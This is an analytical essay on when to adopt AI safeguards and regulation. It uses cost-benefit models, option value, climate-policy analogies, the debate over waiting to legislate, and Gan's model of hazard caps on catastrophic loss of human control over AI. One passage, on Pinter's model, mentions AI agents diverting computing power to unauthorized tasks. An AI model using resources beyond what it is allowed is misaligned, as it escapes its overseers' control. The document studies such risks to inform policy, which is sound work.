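US agencies generally value a life at about $10 million when weighing the costs and benefits of safety rules. By that measure, the $10 billion in the example equals a thousand deaths. A catastrophe that killed one percent of Americans, about 3.4 million people, would count as $34 trillion, and the hazard rate that justifies buying the same safeguard would drop to about 0.0002 percent a year, or one chance in 500,000. No test of a model could show that the hazard rate is lower than that. Anyone who thinks deaths on this scale are a realistic possibility doesn't need to refine the discount rate, because the rule justifies buying the safeguard immediately at any rate.

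Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much a society should spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. To avoid a 1 percent chance of death, a person whose life is valued at $10 million would pay $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, then face the risk once. The risk is 1 percent if they spend nothing on safety. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

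This figure counts only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports far more spending against catastrophes, without appealing to distant generations. When Jones adds as many future people as present ones, at twice the value per life, the best share rises to 29.5 percent.

Nobody has measured how well safety spending works, and Jones's figures for it are guesses. He therefore ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from between 0 and 2 percent and varying the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the period. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in about 33 percent. His approximation shows why it can be zero. With the standard figures, the first dollar spent prevents about three dollars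 of expected loss. If spending is five times less effective, that dollar prevents only 60 cents of loss, and if the initial risk is 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent, it prevents 30 cents, so in either case people are better off not spending it.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a discount rate of 3 percent. They find that even at a 1 percent risk, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate the risk completely, which no known safeguard can do.

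According to Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, which he says is far more than anyone spends now. He compares this with Covid-19, when the country gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he concedes that 4 percent may not have been the right amount.

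These estimates support a large budget but give little guidance on when to spend it. In Jones's model the risk occurs once, at the end of the period, so a dollar spent in the first year does no more good than a dollar spent in the ninth. If the period lasts twenty years instead of ten, the best yearly share falls to 10.2 percent because the spending is spread over more years. A company could accept all of this and still postpone a particular filter until a model needs it, but it could not defend the delay by saying that society can't afford the filter.

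### Who bears the damage

A developer that causes a catastrophe pays for part of it through lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and other people suffer the rest. In the illustration, a developer that bears a tenth of the damage waits to adopt the safeguard until the hazard rate reaches 7 percent a year, ten times the level at which society would want it.

Suppose the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year, while the safeguard keeps getting cheaper. The best time to buy the safeguard is after about 7 months for society and about 35 months for the developer. In present value, the extra 28 months save the developer about $45 million and add about $185 million in expected damage. The developer bears only about $18 million of that damage, so it gains by waiting, without having miscalculated or broken a promise, while society as a whole loses about $140 million.

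The developer's share of the loss tends to shrink as the catastrophe gets bigger, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth $50 billion bears at most 5 percent of a $1 trillion disaster. Fines help only if they are large enough, and the maximum under California's Senate Bill 53, $1 million per violation, is small beside the $35 million a year the developer in the example saves by waiting.

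Competition widens the gap. Jones told Gilson that the race between AI companies is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that slowing down would not change the outcome. In terms of the rule, such a company believes q is small. If attackers can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, a filter on the company's own model removes little of the hazard, so the company has a reason to wait even if it would bear all the damage. When every company reasons like this, all of them wait, although a filter on every model would have removed much of the hazard. Jones suggests taxing the chips that AI runs on and using the money for safety research.

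Not every market failure leads to too little safety or too much AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier may spend too little on safety because the firms' fees don't fully pay it for the benefit, but competition generally pushes the firms to spend more than would maximize the industry's profit. A legal minimum raises spending on safety, though a strict one cuts profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures that embarrass the firm deploying the AI, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot. It fits catastrophes less well because most of the victims are not the firm's customers.

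In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) considers AI agents that divert computing power to unauthorized tasks, which raises the risk of an economy-wide loss. Each investor takes that risk as given, since one firm's choices barely affect it. In a single-sector economy, investors can therefore build too much AI capacity. With two sectors, Pinter constructs a case where they build too little in one of them, and where a small charge on capacity raises welfare in one sector and lowers it in the other. A government that wants developers to account for the full damage would do better to penalize missing safeguards than AI itself.

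### Waiting until compliance is cheap

If the falling price of compliance is the main reason to wait, a legislature could write a law that takes effect only once that price drops to a set level. O'Keefe and Frazier propose such a rule, an "automatability trigger", in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. They expect AI to take over much of the work that AI laws require, such as testing models, watching for security incidents and filing reports. They say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI, and they intend the proposal to appeal to both.

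Their example is a law that fines anyone who exports the weights of certain models without permission. It covers a model if the computing power for its training cost more than $10 million and if the model makes a person without advanced training 50 percent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halves the cost of doing so, compared with someone who has only the internet. At present, finding out whether a model does this takes human experts, whom a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The law would therefore come into force one month after the Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated test exists which

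- wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of the models outside the law and misses no more than 1 percent of those within it,
- is available to every affected firm on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model, and
- produces a summary that a human reviewer can easily understand.

O'Keefe and Frazier put all the numbers in brackets, to show that a legislature would have to choose its own.

The error rates are more demanding than they look. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous. A test that just meets the standard would catch nearly all 10 but would also flag about 10 harmless ones, so about half of its alarms would be false. That is tolerable if a human reviews each alarm. The miss rate is harder to check. To be 95 percent confident that a test misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous models, an official would have to see it catch about 300 of them without a miss. Testers may not have 300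 such models until the danger is widespread, unless they can produce realistic stand-ins. The clause gives the Secretary "reasonable discretion", which might allow a decision on weaker evidence.

Some duties will never meet such a condition. An AI agent can't guard the door of a data centre, and some tests need people to think up attacks. Automation also couldn't shorten a six-month wait before the release of a model's weights, if a law required one. For duties that AI can take over, the proposal may bring compliance tools sooner than a plain delay would, because software companies can expect a market for them. O'Keefe and Frazier also propose that governments subsidize computing power for the tools' developers or promise in advance to buy the tools.

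O'Keefe and Frazier themselves warn that the danger may arrive before the tools, and the gap could be long. In the illustration, a legislature that waited for the price to fall from $100 million to $10 million would wait more than seven and a half years. If the hazard rate were a constant 1 percent a year, it should not wait at all. A legislature could limit the damage by adding a second condition, so that the law takes effect when compliance becomes cheap or when a model shows the dangerous ability, whichever happens first.

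### Does the price fall by itself?

Both the rule and the automatability trigger are based on the assumption that safeguards get cheaper over time. Climate economists had a long dispute about the same assumption. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had drawn up routes to a set of ceilings on atmospheric carbon dioxide, on which emissions soon departed from their usual growth. In 1996, Wigley, Richels and Edmonds published new routes to such ceilings in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, which let emissions grow for longer and then cut them faster. In a technical paper on stabilizing greenhouse gases, the IPCC shows that total long-run emissions are about the same on both sets of routes, and cautions that neither is presented as the best.

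Tol lists the reasons Wigley and colleagues gave why later emissions cuts may be cheaper. Power stations last for decades, so early cuts mean scrapping plants that still work. Alternatives to fossil fuels will improve, later costs count for less, and nature has more time to remove carbon that people emit early. The argument about power stations has only a weak counterpart in AI. A developer may save money by building a safeguard into its next model instead of refitting the current one, but developers replace models so often that this justifies waiting months, not decades. The argument about carbon has no counterpart, because stolen model weights don't decay.

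The remaining reason to wait is the falling price of alternatives to fossil fuels, but critics of Wigley and colleagues replied that these get cheaper largely because people use them. The IPCC's later review, *Critical Factors Affecting the Timing of Emissions Reductions*, distinguishes two cases. If laboratory research lowers the cost, it makes sense to make more of the cuts later. If experience lowers the cost, early cuts have the extra benefit of making later ones cheaper, but cheaper later cuts are also a reason to wait, and either effect can be larger. In a model where the energy system is slow to change, Schwoon and Tol found that experience had only a small effect on early cuts, perhaps even a negative one.

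For AI safeguards, the reason the price falls matters as much as the size of the fall. Suppose that of the 30 percent a year in the illustration, 10 points come from general progress and 20 come only from developers installing safeguards and learning from their mistakes. If all developers wait, the price falls by only 10 percent, and the trigger for society drops from 0.7 to 0.3 percent, before counting any benefit from the learning itself. A single developer that waits while its rivals go ahead still gets the full 30 percent. Each developer therefore has a reason to let the others go first, which is another way private and social calculations differ.

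Many readers took the paper by Wigley and colleagues as a case for no action despite its warnings against that reading, as Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha Duong (1998) complain. Energy systems change slowly, so a country that plans to cut emissions steeply later may have to start preparing immediately. Tol found that under most assumptions the cheapest path starts with small cuts and increases them, but that the first decade's cuts should never be zero.

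Ha-Duong and colleagues calculated the cost of starting to cut emissions in 2020 instead of 1997. Their model finds the cheapest way to stay below a ceiling on atmospheric carbon dioxide, assuming that costs rise with both the speed and the depth of the cuts. Under a ceiling of 550 parts per million, the delay added between 2 and 10 percent to the total cost. Under a ceiling of 450 parts per million, which the world would reach decades sooner, it added between 25 and 72 percent. The discount rate made little difference, changing the figure by at most 7 percentage points. Delay was expensive when the time left before reaching the ceiling was short compared with the time the energy system needs to change.

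Both sides in this debate were looking for the cheapest route to a fixed ceiling, so they mostly left out the harm done along the way. A developer with a capability threshold makes the same simplification when it treats every model below the threshold as harmless. The omission was fairly small for the climate, since according to the IPCC the choice of route to 550 parts per million changes the temperature in 2100 by at most 0.2°C. Leaving out the qhD side of the rule is a much bigger mistake for AI, because a dangerous model could do most of its damage before the developer has confirmed that it crossed a threshold.

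Ha-Duong and colleagues also considered what happens when the ceiling isn't known in advance. With a known ceiling of 550 parts per million, the cheapest plan cut emissions by 3 to 7 percent by 2020. They then made ceilings of 450, 550 and 650 equally likely, with the true one to be revealed in 2020. The average ceiling was the same, but the best cut by 2020 rose to between 9 and 14 percent, because having to speed up for a low ceiling costs more than having done too much for a high one. When the true ceiling wasn't revealed until 2035, the best cut by 2020 was 21 percent.

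## Learning and irreversibility: when waiting is worth it

The climate planners who cut emissions more deeply at first because they did not yet know the ceiling were keeping their options open, and the same reasoning applies to AI. Anyone who expects to know more later should hesitate to take irreversible steps now. This can be an argument for regulating early or for waiting, since society may be unable to undo a harm and a legislature may be unable to repeal a bad rule.

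### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists first worked out the argument for waiting by studying whether to develop wild land. Suppose the owner of a valley can dam it this year or wait and decide next year, but cannot restore the valley once it is dammed. If the owner will learn in the meantime how much people value the valley, waiting has an extra benefit that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses. Arrow and Fisher introduced this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the French economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

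The extra benefit is an option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Environmental economists often call it "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists even for people who don't mind risk, but only if the outcome is uncertain, one of the choices is irreversible and waiting brings information.

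Dixit and Pindyck made the same reasoning familiar in business with their 1994 book on investment. A company that builds a specialized factory can't get its money back, so it may do well to wait even when it expects the factory to make a profit. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how their approach relates to the older one. In regulation, option value favours acting early when the irreversible step is using a dangerous technology, but waiting when that step is spending money on compliance, as with the factory.

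Environmental economists faced this conflict too. According to De Lara's *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2018), early work stressed irreversible damage to nature, and later contributors pointed out that precaution also has unrecoverable costs. De Lara calls the combined result "elusive" because the effects work in opposite directions.

AI has both kinds of irreversibility. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, and laws are hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, note that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They use this to argue against a federal ban on state AI laws, because Congress would be unlikely to reverse it. The argument applies equally to a badly designed federal safety law.

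### A two-period example

In this example with invented figures, a legislature can regulate a new technology in either of two periods. Regulation costs 10 a period and prevents all harm while it is in force. The technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and everyone learns the truth after the first period. There is no discounting.

A legislature that acts now pays 10 in the first period. If it can repeal the rule, it pays another 10 only if the technology turns out to be harmful, so the expected cost is 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12. If it can't repeal the rule, it pays 20.

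The cost of waiting depends on whether the harm is permanent. If a technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and would then do 20 of damage a period until regulated, waiting one period has an expected cost of 6. That is 4 for damage in the first period plus 2 for the legislature to regulate in the second if it has to. But if one unregulated period of a harmful technology causes a permanent loss of 90, the expected cost is 18, and regulating later doesn't reduce it.

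| Choice | Harm that regulation can stop | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | 18 |
| Act now, repeal possible | 12 | 12 |
| Act now, repeal impossible | 20 | 20 |
| Act now, repeal possible, but only use reveals the harm | 14 | 20 |

When regulation can stop the harm, waiting is the best option in every case. When the loss is permanent, acting now is better than waiting if the legislature can repeal the rule, and slightly worse if it can't.

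The case with a permanent loss also illustrates option value. Without learning, regulating in both periods would cost 20 and never regulating would cost 18, so the legislature should not regulate. The prospect of learning reverses that decision by lowering the cost of regulating first from 20 to 12, and this reduction of 8 is the option value.

Most rules fall somewhere between easy and impossible to repeal. If the legislature has a chance s of repealing a rule that proves unnecessary, acting now costs 20 − 8s, which is less than 18 when s is above 25 percent. A rule that guards against a permanent loss can therefore be worth passing even if legislators probably wouldn't repeal it should it prove unnecessary. A clause that makes the law expire unless legislators renew it would improve the odds that an unnecessary rule ends.

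If the loss is permanent and the legislature can repeal the rule, acting now is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 12.5 percent. If the legislature can't repeal the rule, that figure rises to about 22 percent. If regulation can stop the harm and the legislature can repeal the rule, the probability has to exceed 50 percent.

The last row of the table drops the assumption that people learn about the harm whether or not the rule is in place. Suppose they discover it only by using the technology, which the rule prevents. After one period of regulation, the legislature knows no more than it did at the start. Facing a permanent loss, it keeps the rule, because lifting it would save 10 but add 18 in expected damage. Acting now therefore costs 20 even though repeal is possible, and waiting, which costs 18, becomes the better choice. A permanent loss greater than 100 would reverse that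 result. If regulation can stop the harm, the legislature would do better to repeal the rule after one period without knowing whether the technology is harmful. The total cost would then be 14, which is still more than the cost of waiting, 6.

### If time alone brings the answer

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) argue for adopting transformative technologies slowly. In their model, a new technology can replace an old one in every sector of the economy. The new technology improves faster, but it may lead to a disaster, after which it does damage in every sector that uses it. Each of these sectors has a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back to the old technology.

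In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, nobody knows at the outset whether a disaster is coming, but if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster is therefore some evidence that the technology is safe. They start with a 20 percent probability that a disaster is coming, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to count lesser misuses. By Bayes's rule, the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 such years and 3 percent after 40.

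A sector should adopt the technology once the yearly gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to abandon it. That expected loss is the chance of a disaster in the coming year, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the present value of what the sector would then lose. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's gross output, and the sectors that would lose the least should adopt first.

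It is best to adopt the new technology slowly at first, then faster as the years pass without a disaster. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, it takes about 40 years for every sector to adopt the new one. According to the formula, the first sectors start only after about 18 years. Waiting sacrifices little in the early years because the example assumes that the two technologies are equally good at first.

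In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly. With growth of 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The first sectors start sooner, after about 9 years, but by year 30 only about 14 percent of sectors should have adopted, against 29 percent with the slower technology. The model assumes that damage grows in proportion to the technology's power, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also shifts more of the benefit into the distant future, so a short delay loses less of it. This argument for delay would weaken if safeguards could keep the damage from growing with the technology, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption can be best when regulation prevents misuse.

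Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using the technology can correct this. In one example, a disaster would cost a sector four times its yearly output, and the firms would bear half of that. With the slower-growing technology, the right tax starts at about 71 percent of the sector's output, then falls to 30 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 12 percent after 40. A regulator would need to know a great deal about each sector to set such taxes. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a "regulatory sandbox", which bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaves the others free to use it. They prove that some version of this policy is better than no regulation, provided that firms in every sector bear less than the full damage and that the sectors are otherwise alike.

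The sandbox reverses the order of a threshold-triggered pledge, since it starts with the restriction and lifts it as evidence of safety builds up.

### If people learn only by using it

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes what society learns depend on how widely it adopts AI. In its two-period model, a planner chooses the level of adoption. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopted it, so the planner learns nothing if there is no adoption.

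Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 a period but also does damage of 4 a period if AI is harmful, again without discounting. A planner who expects to learn nothing adopts AI only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. If the planner can learn from use and later withdraw AI, full adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of 40 percent. At 30 percent, for example, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.7 in the second, because the planner keeps AI only if it has proved harmless.

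When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning leads the planner to choose a more moderate level of adoption. At a 20 percent probability of harm, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI everywhere. A planner who expects to learn does best to adopt it in two thirds of the economy, because any adoption that proved harmful could not be undone. At 27 percent, the planner would not adopt AI at all without the prospect of learning, but with it adopts AI in about 45 percent of the economy to find out whether it is harmful.

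Gans compares this with what he calls "lab learning", Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society can discover the harm without adopting AI. The table gives his results on how learning affects first-period adoption. An optimistic planner is one who would adopt AI even without the prospect of learning.

| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
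| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The two models therefore differ mainly on whether learning requires use. If it does, delaying use also delays learning. Irreversibility matters too, but it can't explain why a pessimist should speed up in one model and not in the other. Hanemann (1985) had already raised this issue in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointing out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information about the land arrives whether or not anyone develops it.

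Neither assumption fits every danger from AI. Acemoglu and Lensman adopted theirs mostly for simplicity, though they also argue that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is in full use. Gans accepts that lab tests work well for drugs and building materials, where the test resembles real use. Lab tests work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For instance, a trial might show that a chatbot makes students' work harder to assess but miss the new ways of learning that students find over several years.

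The argument for learning by use is weaker for the dangers named in frontier safety frameworks. A developer can test in a lab, though imperfectly, whether a model gives a novice useful advice on weapons, while learning this from use could mean waiting for an attack. Most safeguards also leave people free to use the model for other things, so a filter or a monitoring system doesn't stop society from learning, and monitoring may speed it up. Gans's result is therefore a stronger objection to a ban or a long pause than to such safeguards.

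Gans also considers preparations that make a harm less damaging, such as better cyber defences. When society learns by using a technology and can reverse its adoption, these preparations partly replace early adoption as a way to deal with uncertainty, because discovering a harm is less useful when the harm does little damage.

### When the developer knows more than the regulator

In the models so far, the regulator knows as much as everyone else. In practice, developers see an AI system's abilities first and may withhold unfavorable findings. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the policy with the best worst-case result when the regulator can't observe what a developer is learning and doesn't know how much there is to learn.

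In an invented example, a further step in development brings the developer and society 10 each if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, the step costs society 100, of which the developer bears 20. The developer goes ahead if it puts the probability of danger below a third, but society would want it to stop above about 9 percent. A developer that honestly believes the probability is 15 percent will therefore continue when it shouldn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism".

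Their solution is a fixed tax that the developer pays before it starts, together with a hard quota on how far it may go. The tax does not rise with further research up to the quota, so it gives the developer no reason to ignore what it learns. If the news is bad enough to stop a developer that bears only part of the damage, society would want it to stop too. The quota prevents the developer from continuing past that limit on weak optimism, since it must stop there whatever it believes.

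A tax on each further step fails in the worst case, though it looks gentler than a quota. If the danger is rare and extreme, a developer that sees no sign of it keeps growing slightly more confident, which can be just enough to make the next step worth the tax. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the resulting losses can be unlimited under many policies without a quota. If the regulator is learning too, it should raise or lower the quota as its own view changes, which makes its expertise valuable.

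*Technology Speed Limits*, a later paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), combines the two kinds of learning that divide Gans from Acemoglu and Lensman. Developers learn both by scaling up a technology and by letting time pass, and some side effects may appear only after both. Scaling up is irreversible, while waiting postpones the benefits. In this setting, the policy that does best in the worst case is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the developer may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as it learns.

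The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. A developer that has learned something worrying can stay below the cap without penalty. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society does at least as well under this policy as under direct control. They also prove that, when the number of possible technology levels is finite, this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to change later. If researchers can also develop protections over time, the regulator has another reason to go slowly, and the same kind of policy still works best.

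These results support a cap but do not determine its level, which depends on how likely the regulator thinks the danger is. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the cap and how to enforce it. A policy that is best in the worst case may also give up large benefits in more likely cases. Unlike their quota, a capability threshold gives little protection against weak optimism if the developer can move it.

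### The case for postponing legislation

Commentators who want legislators to wait make much the same argument less formally. In *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) treats the power to regulate as a "real option", the investor's term for a right to act without an obligation. A legislature that passes a law today gives up some flexibility, so it should compare regulating now with regulating later, not with never regulating. Rinehart adds that AI is still subject to law while legislators wait, since more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents already bear on it, along with consumer protection law and the courts.

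John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argued in a 2024 essay that people have been bad at predicting how new technologies would affect society. He wrote that governments mostly dealt with the dangers of cars and aircraft as they learned about them from experience.

This argument is strong when society can survive the mistakes it learns from. A car crash kills a few people but teaches engineers something that saves others. It is like the harm that regulation can stop in the two-period example, where waiting costs half as much as acting. But Rinehart counts only the flexibility that a law takes away. Permanent harm takes away flexibility too, so waiting can also close off options. He says that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but detection helps only if it comes early enough for someone to act, and regulators may need a law to get the information.

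Dean Ball made a more detailed case for waiting in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, written for Hyperdimensional during the 2024 debate over Senate Bill 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from AI that the governor later vetoed. Ball wanted legislators to wait for clearer evidence of danger. He argued that a later law could address the risks that had turned out to be real, and that the evidence would probably prompt action by the federal government, which he thought better suited to the job than California.

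According to Ball, anyone who thinks waiting would be too late must believe three things at once:

- Models will jump from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
- Such a model will be out of control, because its developer releases the weights or guards it badly, an open developer quickly copies it, or a malicious group builds its own.
- Governments will stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

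Ball finds the first belief the most plausible. He doubts the second because building such a model takes billions of dollars, and a company with investors would be unlikely to release it knowingly. He rejects the third most firmly, pointing to how quickly the US government took control of the economy and daily life during the pandemic.

SB 1047's definitions give him some support. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that figure would have taken a new law. Winter and Bullock point out that DeepSeek's far cheaper training made the figure more or less obsolete within months. Legislators who had waited half a year would have known not to rely on it.

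The best reply to Ball is that the three beliefs needn't be likely to justify acting. If each has a 50 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 12.5 percent, which is exactly the break-even point for acting now in the two-period example with a permanent loss of 90. With a loss of 900, a little over 1 percent would be enough. The beliefs probably aren't independent, though, because a sudden jump in ability would leave both developers and governments less time to react.

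Ball's third condition is also stricter than it has to be. A government can be thoroughly alarmed and still take too long to act. Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and writing suitable legal powers takes years, much longer than Ball's 6 to 18 months. They draw a different lesson from the pandemic, recalling that epidemiologists dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020 because it was less common than flu, even though it was spreading exponentially.

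Some of the evidence Ball wanted has since appeared. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock write that releasing a similarly capable model to the public without warning would probably have been legal, and that a U.S. Senate bill to set up federal testing of AI models had no serious chance of passing. So this evidence did not quickly lead to a federal law, although California had already passed the narrower Senate Bill 53.

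### Preparing now and regulating later

Winter and Bullock accept much of the case for waiting. They think governments have usually done badly when they regulated a technology before understanding it, and that such rules are hard to change afterwards. But an option to regulate later is worth little to a government that won't know how to use it. They therefore want governments to hold back from heavy regulation while spending very large sums on the ability to regulate.

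Their programme includes the following:

- Companies report safety information to a government office and publish the less sensitive parts.
- The law protects employees who reveal serious dangers, even if the company has broken no law.
- Governments test models themselves, support independent testers and write voluntary security standards.
- Agencies recruit more experts than they currently need and can update legal definitions without new legislation.

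They think the burden on developers is small. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.

In the two-period example, when regulation can stop the harm, waiting has an expected cost of 6 because the legislature can regulate as soon as it learns the truth. If it then needs another period to build an agency, the harm continues and the expected cost rises to 8. Building the agency in advance is therefore worth up to 2. Because the ability to regulate takes time to develop, as a safeguard does, preparations may be worth starting even when there is good reason to postpone the rule.

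One objection is that an agency with the power to act will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock reply that elected bodies should supervise the agency, and that their measures mostly provide information and staff. They worry more about the abuse of emergency powers. They believe that in a contract dispute with Anthropic, the US government misused powers meant for wartime emergencies and foreign adversaries. They therefore leave broader emergency powers out of their programme, although a government would want these powers in a sudden catastrophe.

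They overstate the case for spending. They say governments should spend almost without limit, because even a 5 percent chance of some positive effect on so important a technology would repay the cost many times over. Whether it would depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a programme has a 5 percent chance of working, and would then lower the probability of a $34 trillion catastrophe by a hundredth of a percentage point. Its expected benefit is $170 million, so a government that paid $1 billion for it would waste most of the money. Many of the measures they propose are cheap enough for the expected benefit to exceed the cost, but each has to meet that standard separately.

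More seriously, preparation does little against permanent harm that occurs before the government decides to act. In the example, even with an excellent agency, a legislature that waits still faces an expected loss of 18, because the damage happens in the first period. The agency helps only if it can warn of the danger before the technology is in use and someone has the authority to stop it. The reporting and testing that Winter and Bullock propose could provide the warning, but their proposal leaves most binding rules for later.

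## When the safety work should be done

Engineers already know how to build the filter and the secure data centre in the earlier examples. To keep control of an AI more capable than its makers, a developer would also need reliable methods for giving it the intended goals (alignment), understanding what happens inside it (interpretability) and testing it. Researchers haven't yet discovered many of these methods, so a developer can't order them when a model reaches a threshold.

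Research on stronger models may be more productive, because researchers can study the systems that worry them most and use them as assistants. But what they learn early protects every later model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a sceptic's argument that most preparations other than alignment can wait until after superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities), because an aligned superintelligence could solve the remaining problems. Alignment has to come first, because nobody could safely hand that problem to an AI that was not yet aligned.

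### Proposals to slow the frontier

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, published four options for slowing the leading American companies. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes them:

- a temporary pause in improving the most capable models, with all computing power serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research
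- a lag on the models that companies use for their own AI research, for example nine months
- a cap on risk, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors judging the risk

Only the cap works like a threshold-triggered pledge, since it requires nothing extra until the danger reaches a stated level. The minimum shares apply from the first day, whatever the models can do.

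Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that September. By Gan's account, Amodei thinks slower progress could allow another year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing. He also thinks safety researchers achieve much more with current models than with those of a few years earlier. That is as much a reason to start now as to wait for better models.

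A country can slow AI development for only so long before a rival catches up. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead and estimates that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, therefore asks whether a regulator can promise limits on both danger and delay.

### A lab with three uses for its computing power

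Gan's model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, a lab uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research (making models stronger) and 5 percent for safety research. Computing power doubles every six months, and better models speed up the research on their successors. Capability therefore rises slowly for a year and then accelerates. The whole period lasts 18 months, and the lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three.

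The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the risk has two sources. Gan calls the first state hazard, which is the risk from each month that a lab operates an AI system. The second, step hazard, is the risk from advancing to a stronger system, and it depends on the size of the step, not on how fast the lab takes it. A lab that slows down takes the same steps but operates dangerous systems for longer, so slowing down is not safer in itself. It helps mainly if the lab learns something in the meantime.

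Safety knowledge, S, scales both risks down:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

Here F is capability, from 0 to 1; h(F) is the monthly hazard of operating a model; and k(F) is the hazard per unit of capability gained. Each additional 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) units of knowledge halves the hazard rate at a given capability and pace.

Nobody has measured how much knowledge a month of research produces in these units. Gan infers a figure from a worked example in which the AI Futures Project judges the probability of catastrophe to be 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent if the government caps each company's risk. He treats the second case as a 12-month pause at the start. A month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share would then remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard, which he calls the fitted productivity.

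### The shortest possible learning time

Suppose the regulator caps the hazard rate at c a month. Before any safety knowledge, operating the final model has a hazard rate of h(1). To bring that part alone under the cap, the lab needs h(1) × e^(−S) ≤ c, or at least ln(h(1)/c) of knowledge. If v is the fastest rate at which it can learn, the time it needs is at least

T = ln(h(1)/c) / v.

Reordering the safety work cannot shorten it. In Gan's scenario, the hazard h(1) is 2.82 a month, so an unprotected final model would cause a catastrophe within about 11 days on average. The cap is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 0.016 for each of three companies. The lab must therefore cut the hazard 57-fold, which is about 5.8 halvings (a natural logarithm of about 4.05).

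The lab gains 0.086 units of knowledge a month when it uses its usual 5% of computing power for safety research. Using all of it, 20 times as much, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, or about 0.236 units a month, because Gan assumes that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest has diminishing returns. At this maximum rate, each halving takes 2.9 months and the lab needs at least 17.2 months in total.

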